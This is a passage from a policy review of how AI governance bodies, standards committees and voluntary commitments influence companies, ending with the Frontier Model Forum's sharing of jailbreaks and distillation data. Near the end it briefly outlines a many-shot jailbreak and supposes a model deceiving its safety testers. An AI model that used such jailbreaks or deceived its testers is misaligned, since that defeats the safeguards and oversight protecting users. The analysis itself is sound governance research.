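WITNESS, which helps people use video to defend human rights, had a better experience, or at least enough reason to stay. It announced in *WITNESS joins the Partnership on AI* that it would co-chair a working group whose first subject was AI and media. It later supported the synthetic-media framework and contributed a case study. In MacArthur Foundation's *Leveraging Diversity to Advance Beneficial AI*, its director, Sam Gregory, explains that WITNESS got involved early because companies had built social media without input from human rights defenders, and the results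 included harassment and hate speech. Meedan also described civil society's perspective as necessary when it joined the framework.

These are good reasons for taking part, but they don't describe what taking part achieved. The setting was also friendly, because the MacArthur Foundation has given the Partnership $2.6 million since 2017 and a member of the foundation's staff served as the Partnership's vice chair. On the same page, the Partnership's chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, says its work is "driving changes in practices across industry".

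Access Now and WITNESS could both be right about their own experience because they wanted different things. WITNESS works on video, the subject of one of the Partnership's largest projects. The framework's main requests were for consent and labels, which a company can usually provide without giving up a product. Access Now wanted companies to end a line of business. Companies are probably more responsive to groups that ask for less. The chemical industry's better record on accidents than on pollution also suggests this.

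Organizations that leave have to justify leaving, while those that stay have to justify the staff time and may value the contacts. Neither group is typical of the whole membership, most of which has said nothing in public. A fairer test would ask a range of members the same questions when they joined and again some years later, even if they had left by then.

Members may also be more critical in private. A researcher who worked with Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, wrote in The Intercept that Ito had complained to technology and finance executives about a policy group the lab belonged to. By the researcher's account, Ito thought the group had watered down objections to using algorithms to decide who should be jailed before trial. His complaint became public only because the researcher wrote about it.

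### Relationships with policymakers

If trust matters as much as Leibowicz's interviewees thought, writing research up clearly for officials will not be enough to get it used. In *Troubling translation*, Oduro, Marwick and colleagues (2025) make this argument about sociotechnical research, which examines how a technology and the society around it affect each other. Using two case studies, they argue that the common advice to "translate" findings for policymakers overlooks how complicated policymaking is, and that researchers also need meaningful relationships with the people involved.

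The finding fits the work of Cash and colleagues, who treated translation as only one part of what an effective organization does. But two cases can't show how often researchers with equally good relationships failed. Three of the four authors work at Data & Society, a research institute that tries to influence AI policy, so they know such work well and have a stake in how people think it should be done.

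Serena Oduro's experience with NIST shows that participants can have little influence on the process they take part in. *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025) describes the November 2023 workshop at which NIST began planning the US AI Safety Institute. NIST had proposed a working group on society and technology. Oduro asked NIST to have all the groups consider civil society's concerns, since bias can affect the testing of a model as much as its social uses. NIST did not do so, and the society and technology group became one on safety and security.

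One request at a public workshop is not a lasting relationship, so this episode doesn't contradict the article. It is also what one would expect of a body whose agenda NIST controls, however well its staff know the people asking. A drawback of lasting relationships is that they favor organizations that can afford to keep the same person in the same meetings for years.

### What standards experts told researchers

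The time that participation takes is a recurring complaint in standards work. For the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), Christine Galvagna interviewed seven people with experience of European or AI standards, most of them involved in JTC 21. Philippe Saint-Aubin, who represented the European trade unions, estimated that work on a single standard takes two to ten hours a month for two to five years. Members who miss the dull early meetings have little standing in the important arguments later. Chiara Giovannini of the consumer body ANEC said that some of its national counterparts had missed meetings, lost their good standing under the rules, and then had their contributions disregarded.

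Saint-Aubin commented on a 60-page standard and found the unions' suggestions in one footnote. Giovannini recalled that six years of work on another standard changed a single line. David Filip, who worked on standards for Huawei, said that even industry experts were lucky to get between one and three lines into a final text, so the unions' stories don't show by themselves that industry shut everyone else out. The amount of surviving text is a poor measure of influence unless someone also counts the companies' rejected proposals.

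Giovannini gave a more telling example from a standard limiting the surface temperature of household appliances. ANEC brought evidence from specialists in burns hospitals that the existing limits were unsafe, but the industry representatives, who could have changed them, kept them anyway. She believed they wanted to avoid the cost of thicker or different materials. In another case, lift manufacturers settled on a color contrast for buttons that was too low for people with poor sight, and the European Commission declined to endorse the standard.

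The best evidence that outsiders changed something comes from people who had no obvious reason to flatter them. Filip, who led an international working group on trustworthy AI, said that Saint-Aubin had helped to shape its agenda and drawn attention to decent work when others were thinking mainly about industry and infrastructure. Ansgar Koene of the accounting firm Ernst & Young chaired a group writing a standard on algorithmic bias for the IEEE, an engineers' association. Participants without a computer science background prompted annexes on cultural differences and on how legal systems treat bias, which the institute says the standard would not otherwise have included. Koene's example comes closer than any of the Partnership's to satisfying all four links of the test, though it rests on his recollection and concerns the content of the standard, not what companies did with it.

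Outside expertise had less effect on the hardest questions because the committees tried not to answer them. Koene said that JTC 21's experts "dance around" phrases in the law such as an "appropriate level of accuracy", because they felt they had no right to decide what society should accept. James Davenport, a mathematician on the committee, gave the example of software that shortlists job applicants. No British or EU law specifies whether a fair list has equal numbers of men and women or matches the proportions among those who applied, but the software has to do one or the other. The experts therefore planned to standardize procedures and record-keeping. According to *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies' guidelines also forbid them to address legal compliance.

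Clark Miller worried that such committees would quietly settle political questions as if they were technical. These interviewees instead describe committees that leave the question open for each company to answer itself, which gives the public no more say than if the committee had settled it.

Galvagna did the interviews in spring 2022, when JTC 21 had barely started and the Commission had not finalized its request. According to *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026), the committee's draft standard on quality management was in public enquiry in October 2025. The interviews are therefore much better evidence about barriers to taking part than about what the AI Act standards will contain. The appliance and lift disputes did not involve AI, and the institute found no sign at the time that JTC 21 was ignoring evidence in the same way.

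The sample was small partly because most of the committee members Galvagna could identify declined an interview, and most national standards bodies didn't reply when she asked for contacts. The seven who agreed spoke under their own names, which probably made them more careful about criticizing colleagues. Galvagna belonged to a trade union task force on AI and had once applied, unsuccessfully, for her student-led organization to join the committee as a liaison. A technology ethics lab backed by IBM, which had several employees on JTC 21, funded the research. Few people study these committees without some tie to them, and neither connection discredits the interviews.

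### Staff inside the companies

Employees of AI companies are best placed to say whether outside advice changed a product, but they are among the hardest people to interview. Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) noted in *Going public* that there was little evidence about attitudes to public participation inside commercial labs, where much of the important development takes place.

Researchers often need to be insiders to get access. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) studied a company whose AI governance officer was the paper's first author. Eight staff members took part in a workshop during working hours. The researchers told them that refusing to share their data would not affect their jobs, and brought in someone from outside to help run the workshop and take independent notes, but could not promise complete anonymity in such a small group. Employees may hesitate to tell their AI governance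 officer that nobody follows the rules. The study also concerns governance within one company, so it can't show whether an outside body had any influence there.

The Frontier Model Forum is even harder to study this way. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), very few details are public about how its members share information. An engineer whose lab was warned of a serious flaw by another lab probably couldn't discuss it with a researcher, whether the lab fixed the flaw or managers ignored the warning. Confidentiality therefore hides the Forum's best successes and its worst failures. A researcher with confidential access could learn more by interviewing the sender and recipient of a warning separately than by asking members whether they find the Forum useful.

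## Tracing recommendations into company practice and law

Guidance, company policies and laws have dates and exact wording, so a researcher can compare a boundary organization's recommendation with a later policy or law to check whether anyone adopted it. These records are useful because people can misremember whose idea something was.

### How to trace a recommendation

Tracing works best with unusual recommendations. Almost every set of AI principles includes testing models before release, so a lab that does this could have got the idea from anywhere, including its own engineers. A lab's policy is much better evidence of influence if it repeats a rare recommendation or cites the document a recommendation came from.

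A policy that appeared before a recommendation usually can't have come from it. The policy may instead have shaped the recommendation, because companies often help write the guidance. A company can describe what it already does, have that included in the guidance, and then announce that it complies. Researchers therefore also need to know what the company was already doing and what it had promised elsewhere.

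A match between two documents shows adoption only on paper. Adoption in practice requires a changed decision, which is the third link in the test for knowledge transfer.

### The Partnership's guidance on foundation models

*PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (Partnership on AI, 2023) is well suited to tracing because it consists of 22 short guidelines. It covers foundation models, general-purpose models that other developers can build on. The full list applies to the most capable models, for which the Partnership recommended restricted access at first. When it announced the guidance on October 24, 2023, the Partnership named Meta and Microsoft among the companies whose experts had worked on it (Partnership on AI, 2023).

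The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the obvious documents to compare with the Partnership's guidance. All three set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon, and describe what the lab will do when a model reaches one. Anthropic's framework can't have come from the guidance, because it was published five weeks earlier, on September 19, 2023 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). OpenAI published its first version that December and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, so the guidance could have influenced both.

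Their frameworks overlap with the Partnership's list, for instance on testing models for danger before release, but OpenAI and Google had already promised the White House in July 2023 to do this. The Partnership's list also has no capability thresholds, which are the central feature of both frameworks. These thresholds closely resemble those in Anthropic's earlier policy, so if the two labs copied anyone, it was more likely Anthropic than the Partnership.

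The Partnership's less common recommendations are a better test. One was a "Pre-Systems Card", in which a company would disclose its planned tests and risk management before it began developing a model. The first versions of the three frameworks are a partial match at best, because they described testing in general terms but did not require a plan like this for each new model.

The Partnership also asked companies to measure and disclose severe risks to the labor market. OpenAI had already done some of this in March 2023, seven months before the guidance, when its researchers published estimates of how many jobs language models could affect. On environmental impact, Google published figures in August 2025, after the guidance, for the energy use, water use and carbon emissions of a typical text request to its Gemini model. But the figures left out training, and Google had been publishing company-wide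 environmental reports for years, under growing public pressure over data centers.

In another guideline, the Partnership called for policies on retiring models, with clear criteria for when to do it. Anthropic made commitments about retired models in November 2025, but they differed from the guideline. They were mainly to preserve the models and to interview them before retirement, partly out of concern for the models' own welfare.

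These comparisons show no clear case of a lab adopting something because the Partnership recommended it. The Partnership could still have influenced labs in ways that don't show up in a safety framework, such as through a Microsoft employee taking an idea back from a drafting meeting. Its influence might also be greater at smaller companies, which have fewer specialists and more use for a ready-made list. The Partnership planned to publish yearly case examples of companies applying the guidance, which would have helped to measure its influence if they had included what each company did beforehand.

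Most of the other evidence is about how the guidance was circulated. The OECD's *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* lists it in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. Partnership on AI's *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines* offers it to the European Union as a model, and Partnership on AI's *Meaningful AI Policy Requires Inclusive, Multistakeholder Participation* describes two listening sessions the Partnership held with NIST in March 2024. These documents show that officials had the chance to use the Partnership's work, but not that any official changed a text because of it.

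Commenters' influence on the recommendations is easier to document. People who commented on the 2023 version wanted more attention to companies that adapt, host or build on someone else's model. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) added guidance for those companies and credited the comments. The Partnership has also begun to collect a baseline for measuring the effect of its recommendations. Its *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* reviewed where organizations were already adopting four recommended practices for recording what happens after a model's release.

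### From NIST's framework into state law

Lawmakers can give a voluntary document legal force by referring to it, as *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* points out. This has happened to the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023 but has no power to enforce. The framework describes how organizations can govern AI work and identify, measure and manage its risks.

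Texas gives companies that follow the framework a partial defense against liability. Its AI law, in force since January 2026, bans certain intentionally harmful uses of AI. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defense if it substantially complies with NIST's version of the framework for generative AI, or with a similar recognized framework. The original version of Colorado's 2024 AI law gave NIST's framework a larger role. It would have required companies using AI for decisions about matters such as jobs and loans to have a risk-management program, and it named NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as benchmarks for judging that program. But legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026.

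The framework's influence is much easier to trace than that of the Partnership's guidance because the laws name the framework. It served as a boundary object by giving legislators who lacked a definition of good risk management one that companies, academics and officials had already commented on. But the laws provide only paper evidence about companies. To use the legal defense, a company must prove that it follows the framework, and a thick file of risk assessments may be enough even if the assessments never stopped a release. Court cases in which a company relied on the defense would be more informative, particularly if the state had examined the work behind the file.

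California's SB 53 is less specific. It mainly requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a safety framework. They must explain how the framework incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practice, but can choose which ones. According to Rijo, the law applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, signed in amended form in March 2026, uses the same revenue threshold.

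A few labs had been publishing safety frameworks voluntarily since 2023, so here a company practice became law. That counts as knowledge transfer if legislators learned from the labs which rules were workable. It could equally mean that the labs had set the terms of their own regulation, since a law based on existing frameworks requires little new from companies that already have one.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is worth

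ISO/IEC 42001 reached companies commercially, with outside auditors certifying companies against it and customers able to ask for the certificate before they buy. Amazon's cloud business announced a certification in November 2024, and Anthropic did so in January 2025. Microsoft has accepted the certificate as evidence from its suppliers of AI systems. The certificate is the kind of members-only benefit favored in club theory.

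Certification is better evidence than a company's own promise, since an auditor has at least looked at how the company runs its AI work. But it covers a defined part of the business, which customers have to read the certificate to identify. Certified companies may also have had good procedures before they applied. Nobody has compared certified and uncertified AI companies over time, as King and Lenox did for chemical plants, so the number of certificates measures demand for the standard and is very little evidence of safety.

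In Europe, ISO/IEC 42001 certification now has a rival in EN 18286, the European quality management standard. Dr. Datenschutz's *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch*, a German consultancy's guide to which evidence counts under the AI Act, discusses both standards, of which only EN 18286 brings a legal advantage.

### European standards and the law that waited for them

The AI Act sets out companies' obligations in general terms, and harmonised standards supply the detail. For example, Article 17 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring or law enforcement, to have a quality management system. Once the Commission has published a harmonised standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, following that standard gives a company a presumption of conformity. A company may comply in another way, but it must then show that its method is good enough. Most companies will probably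 follow the standard because it is safer, so the people who draft it have considerable influence over what the law means in practice.

For a long time the route did not exist. JTC 21, the European committee responsible, missed one deadline after another.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Commission requests standards for high-risk AI |
| April 2025 | First deadline passes |
| August 2025 | Extended deadline passes |
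| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC announce measures to speed up the work |
| November 2025 | Commission proposes postponing the high-risk rules |
| July 8, 2026 | EU adopts the postponement |
| July 12, 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the first standard, EN 18286 |
| August 2, 2026 | Original start date for most high-risk rules |
| October 14, 2026 | Commission publishes the reference to EN 18286 |

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers updated in October 2026, gives the two missed deadlines. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives the 2026 dates for the standard. Prickett, in *First standard for EU AI Act targets quality management regime*, reported that CEN and CENELEC had made clear that speed was a priority. One measure allowed some late drafts to be published straight after a successful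 public enquiry, without the usual separate final vote. This saved months but removed a stage at which a national body could have objected.

Without the postponement, companies would have had to comply for ten weeks before they could rely on even one standard. The others, on subjects such as risk management and cybersecurity, were still in development in October 2026.

The Commission's first plan would have tied the start of the high-risk rules to the committee's progress. The rules were due to apply in August 2026, or in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. The Commission proposed that they instead apply six or 12 months after it confirmed that standards or other support were available, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing by the law firm MoFo. JTC 21 had indicated that the full set of standards might not be ready before December 2026. The proposal also set a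 final date by which the rules would apply regardless, according to *EU AI Act* (2025), by the law firm Cooley.

This would have given a private committee partial control over when a public law took effect. Companies supply many of the committee's members, and companies that disliked the rules would have had a reason to keep arguing over drafts. The version the EU adopted instead sets fixed dates of December 2, 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those in regulated products. The rules will apply 16 and 12 months later than planned, respectively, whether or not JTC 21 has finished its standards.

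JTC 21's delays changed the law more visibly than anything it had written. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators cited the late standards as a reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. They also blamed national governments for being slow to set up the authorities and procedures the AI Act requires. Politicians were also worried about Europe's competitiveness, so some postponement might have happened even if the standards had been on time. Raposo, who considers the Act excessive, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time.

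The delay doesn't show that companies deliberately held up the work. Drafting standards for a new technology by consensus is slow, and uncertainty about the rules also hurts companies. But a committee can evidently shape a law by failing to produce something the law depends on, and tracing only finished texts would miss this.

EN 18286 is a clear case of adoption on paper. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the consumer organization ANEC contributed from the beginning and pressed for clear requirements, but it doesn't identify any clause that ANEC changed. The standard could change a good deal, because it turns Article 17 into steps that a company can follow and an auditor can check. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) goes further and says that the standard "changes everything". However, Article 17 doesn't bind anyone until December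 2027, so companies have had little time and no legal obligation to change how they work.

### Who changed the EU code of practice

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, come under a different part of the AI Act. The Commission had not requested harmonised standards for them by October 2026, and it directs developers to a voluntary code of practice instead. A developer can use the code to help show that it complies with the Act, but the European Parliament's researchers point out that following it gives no presumption of conformity.

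The code is well suited to testing influence because readers can compare the final version, published in July 2025, with the three drafts the Commission published in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. Nobody outside JTC 21 can make the same comparison for its standards. Independent experts chaired the work on the code, and nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society could comment.

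Civil society lost ground on discrimination and then recovered some of it. The first draft of the code included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers of the most powerful models would have to assess. The third draft listed it as one of several additional risks for companies to consider, and rights groups objected strongly. The final code requires developers to look for risks to fundamental rights when they identify systemic risks, but it guarantees full treatment for only four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation.

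Companies had mixed success as well. Google and others criticized the drafts' requirements for testing by outsiders. The final code kept outside testing but lets a developer go without it if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer has searched and can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could be broad, because few organizations have the skills and security to test a frontier model.

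These changes are consistent with influence from both sides, but the order of events doesn't prove it. The chairs may have narrowed the list of risks because companies wanted it shorter, or because the chairs themselves thought discrimination did not fit the Act's definition of a systemic risk. Access to the chairs was also unequal. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained that model developers got their own workshops with the chairs, while civil society had fewer chances to speak. A published reason for each change would have made the drafts much stronger evidence of what influenced them.

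Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that had signed the code by August 2025. Meta refused, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright.

Meta and xAI evidently expected the code to require something of them, or to be used against them later, since they otherwise had little reason to turn down the good publicity of signing. For the companies that did sign, the code may have required little beyond what they were already doing. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had safety frameworks, and the safety chapter is largely about having one and following it.

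Signing the code became more consequential on August 2, 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine developers and the rules on general-purpose models became enforceable, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported. Some of the code's requirements were still unclear. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the code's commitment on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. Developers must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that the system works. Fifteen months after the code appeared, this measure needed the most clarification, according to the report.

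A lab could satisfy that measure on paper by writing four job descriptions. The same commitment also requires it to give the people concerned enough staff, money, information and computing power, which are harder to fake and which an inspector could check against budgets and computing logs.

### Scoring companies on their White House promises

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included testing models, sharing information about dangers, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and labeling AI-generated content. The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept these commitments.

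Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did their own check of whether companies had kept their promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, using the original wording, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of them separately scored every company on every item, 480 judgments in all. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. Many disagreements arose because the commitments were vague, such as promises to "empower" trust and safety teams and to work on "protecting children".

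The average score was 53%. OpenAI got 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%, while Apple got 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The next weakest was rewards for outsiders who report flaws, at 34%. No company got credit for helping citizens to understand AI.

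A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence. The low score on model weights is hard to interpret because a company may have good reasons for keeping its security measures private. Secrecy is a less plausible explanation for the low score on rewards for reporting flaws, because these rewards only work if people know about them.

The items on sharing information show how far apart paper and practice can be.

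| Item | Companies credited, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Belongs to a forum or mechanism for sharing information | 16 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Shares non-public information with government | 2 |

Every signatory got the first point because it belonged to the consortium that NIST convenes. Wang and colleagues gave no further points for membership because they found no evidence that companies were sharing risks or non-public information through the consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the last point, for agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, test their models directly.

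Members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Membership helped directly with the item on sharing risks, but that item is worth only about three percentage points. The Forum has also published technical reports partly meant to help companies keep such commitments.

The Forum can't be credited with the whole difference, and its members might have scored just as well without it, because only developers of the most advanced models can join. The White House had written the commitments with those companies in mind, and all six were in the first group to sign. Inflection, the only other company in that group, scored 37%, but most of its staff had left for Microsoft in early 2024. Some of the lower-scoring companies barely develop models of their own, so they had no weights to protect.

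The audit also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. A company got the point for doing what it had promised, even if it had been doing so for years. It could also get a point while doing something that worked against the promise. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they changed because of a commitment, which is the information the fourth link requires.

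Later trackers have the same problem when they count safety frameworks. Twenty companies eventually signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, launched at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and promised to publish a framework. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 that had published one by 2025. The other eight clearly broke or delayed their promise, but the count can't show whether the 12 followed their frameworks when a release was at stake.

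A tracker that records only whether a company has a safety framework can miss what the company does when it releases a model. Google had a framework and had promised the White House that it would report on the safety of significant new models. In March 2025 it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public, but it published a model card with safety information only about three weeks later. Google regarded the first version as experimental, which may or may not be a fair defense.

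### Whether content labels survive an upload

Researchers and journalists can test how companies label AI-generated media without the companies' help. C2PA's standard lets a toolmaker attach a signed record to a file, for example to identify the AI tool that made a video. Viewers benefit only if the tool attaches the record and the platform preserves it when processing the upload and displays it where people will look.

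In the White House audit, companies averaged 92% on labeling and provenance, the highest score of the eight commitments. Companies that made no audio or visual models automatically got full marks, which inflated the average. The eight companies that did make them still averaged 84%, and six of those eight sat on C2PA's steering committee.

Field tests produced much worse results. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded a fake video made with OpenAI's Sora to eight social media platforms. Only YouTube gave viewers any indication that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would see it. Google, which owns YouTube, was on the C2PA steering committee, as were the owners of several platforms that showed no notice. The same month, the technology publication Indicator tested more than 500 AI-generated posts on several platforms and found that only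 about 30% were labeled correctly.

These tests are limited because the Post used a single video, platforms change their systems often, and some of Indicator's posts may have come from tools that attach no C2PA record. The tests also can't always show whether a platform deleted the record or kept it without displaying it, though viewers don't see it in either case.

The platforms lacked a strong enough reason to use C2PA's standard. A toolmaker can add a record without spoiling its product, whereas a platform may have to tell users that a popular post is fake. Lack of knowledge is an unlikely explanation, since the platforms' engineers had helped develop the standard and presumably understood it. The failure also doesn't mean that the standard is technically poor.

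## Case reports of safety information passed between labs and to governments

The most direct evidence of knowledge transfer is a case in which someone warned a lab or a government about a danger and the recipient acted on the warning. Several such cases are public. The clearest involve government testers, and one involves an email to an inbox for tips from the public. The Frontier Model Forum, which exists partly to pass such warnings between labs, reports that its members exchange them and have become safer as a result, but it has not described any warning in enough detail for outsiders to check.

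### The Forum's agreement

In March 2025 all the Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about dangers specific to frontier AI. The Forum had spent about a year working out with the companies' experts and lawyers what competitors could tell one another. According to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers three categories:

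- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws that could make a model unsafe or insecure, such as a jailbreak, which is a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards.
- **Threats:** who is trying to break into or manipulate models, and how they go about it.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

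The agreement also limits how recipients may use the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses: detecting threats, developing models safely, planning for incidents, evaluating models, improving safeguards, safety research, writing safety policies, monitoring for misuse, and finding weaknesses in a company's own systems. A lab that receives a set of jailbreaks could therefore train its next model to resist them, but could not use them to improve the model's programming ability.

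These limits help with two legal problems. The first is antitrust law, which restricts what competitors can tell each other because companies that exchange plans can also fix prices or keep a newcomer out of the market. A list of safety purposes makes it easier to show that they were not colluding. The second is intellectual property. An account of how a safeguard failed may reveal how it works, and the sender needs some assurance that a rival won't use it to build a product.

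The Forum has set up legal and technical arrangements to deal with both problems. It has not published the agreement, so outsiders can't see what happens to a company that misuses information. The published descriptions don't include a duty to share, so a member that didn't disclose a serious flaw would apparently not break any rule.

### What the members shared

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had supported their efforts to make their models safer. By May, the Forum credited the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms." It had also used the information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve either legitimate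 research or an attack.

The Forum named no cases. It did not say how many flaws members had reported, how many of these the recipients already knew about, or how long anyone took to fix one, so its account doesn't show whether members shared a few old jailbreaks or thousands of new ones. Most helpfully, it said that the exchange brings together the teams building technical defenses. If so, warnings probably reach people who can act on them, rather than stopping with the policy staff.

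The closest thing to a named case predates the agreement. The Forum had tried briefing researchers at other firms on material that members were publishing, including OpenAI's reports on malicious users and several jailbreaks from Anthropic. The Forum did not identify the jailbreaks. In April 2024, Anthropic published a well-known jailbreak in which an attacker fills a long prompt with invented examples of a model giving harmful answers, and said that it had told other developers beforehand.

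Private notice of a flaw shortly before publication gives recipients a head start, which can matter because attackers read the same papers. But the recipients would have learned of the flaw soon anyway, and the Forum has not reported what any of them did with the extra time.

### Who is still outside

The Frontier Model Forum's founding mandate, from July 2023, was to set up secure ways of sharing information among companies, governments and others with a stake in AI safety. Its *FMF Information Sharing* explicitly includes civil society among these groups. In May 2026, only the six member companies were taking part, and the Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments. It planned to expand first to other frontier AI companies. xAI was among those outside, although a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's.

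The Frontier Model Forum keeps governments at a distance because, it warns, companies will share less if telling the group about a problem can trigger a duty to report it. It distinguishes information sharing, which is continuous and voluntary, from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority, usually because the law requires it. In slides for a NIST workshop in May 2026, the Forum stated that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting.

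Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, addressed the gap in testimony to a US House subcommittee the following month. Meserole (2026) said in *The AI Security Landscape* that many labs already had their own voluntary channels to the US government, including to CAISI, and urged policymakers to improve existing channels before creating new ones. He also asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law allows companies to share, and on when the public could obtain information companies had volunteered to an agency. More than a year after the agreement, the Forum evidently still saw legal uncertainty as an obstacle.

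There is little sign of a change since then. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* list, which runs to July 31, 2026, includes no progress report on information sharing after the May brief. Meanwhile, OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with two other members, Anthropic and Google, on a separate planned standards organization. It would be modeled on the self-regulatory body for American brokers and investment firms, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). That body can fine and expel its members, but it answers to a federal regulator, and the AI organization would have no such regulator. The Information reported that the companies hoped to launch the AI organization by early 2027.

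In October, the White House and some leading labs also released a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Londono (2026) regards it as a step toward self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. Either plan could eventually lead to more people being told about a danger, but neither is yet evidence that this has happened.

### Pooling information on copycats

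The outline of one exchange through the Forum is public. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect competitors that were copying their models. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

The copying method is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. Labs routinely do this with their own models to produce smaller, cheaper versions. They object when others distill their models without permission, a practice they call adversarial distillation.

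Labs have a good technical reason to share what they observe. A company that wants to copy a model needs a very large number of answers, and it can spread its requests over many accounts and several labs. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) acknowledges that every common method of copying a model this way also has innocent uses. A single lab may therefore see only what looks like heavy use by a few customers. If two labs notice the same pattern in the same week and tell each other, they are more likely to recognize it as copying.

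The Forum's safety argument is that a student model can acquire a teacher's abilities without its safeguards. If the copier then releases the student openly, criminals can use it and the original developer can't cut off their access. The commercial argument is that unauthorized distillation reduces American labs' profits, by billions of dollars a year according to US officials' estimates reported in The Star's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026).

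The labs' definition of adversarial distillation depends more on who owns the original model than on how dangerous the copy is. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told a US Senate committee that people in the field largely accept distillation by researchers who aren't trying to build a commercial competitor. The Forum's brief counts distillation as authorized if it is done within a company or under a permissive open-source license. That definition doesn't depend on whether the developer adds safeguards, so a competitor's unauthorized copy with excellent safeguards is adversarial, but a copy of an openly licensed model with no added safeguards is not.

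The safety concern can still be sincere, and governments have their own reasons to share it. An article in Just Security argues that the US has an interest in keeping copied capabilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems, whatever happens to American companies' profits. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Washington policy institute IAPS, argues that the labs' own defenses are necessary but not enough, and calls for government action.

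This case shows that rival labs will exchange sensitive operational details through the Forum, but it is much weaker evidence that they would share information that hurt them. Here the sender loses nothing by warning a rival, and the party that suffers is a competitor outside the group. A lab that discovered its model had deceived its safety testers would face a very different choice, since a warning could embarrass it and help a rival avoid the same delay. The antitrust problem is also most acute in the distillation work, because the companies are cooperating to shut out another company. Meserole said that guidance on this subject would be especially valuable.

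It is also unclear how much the pooling achieved. Google and OpenAI had both written publicly about distillation on February 12, and Anthropic did so on February 23, the day the Forum issued its brief. All three therefore knew about the general problem by April, though lists of suspicious accounts or patterns of use could still have been new to them. In November, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reported, citing Reuters, that the Chinese company Moonshot had started copying Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out.

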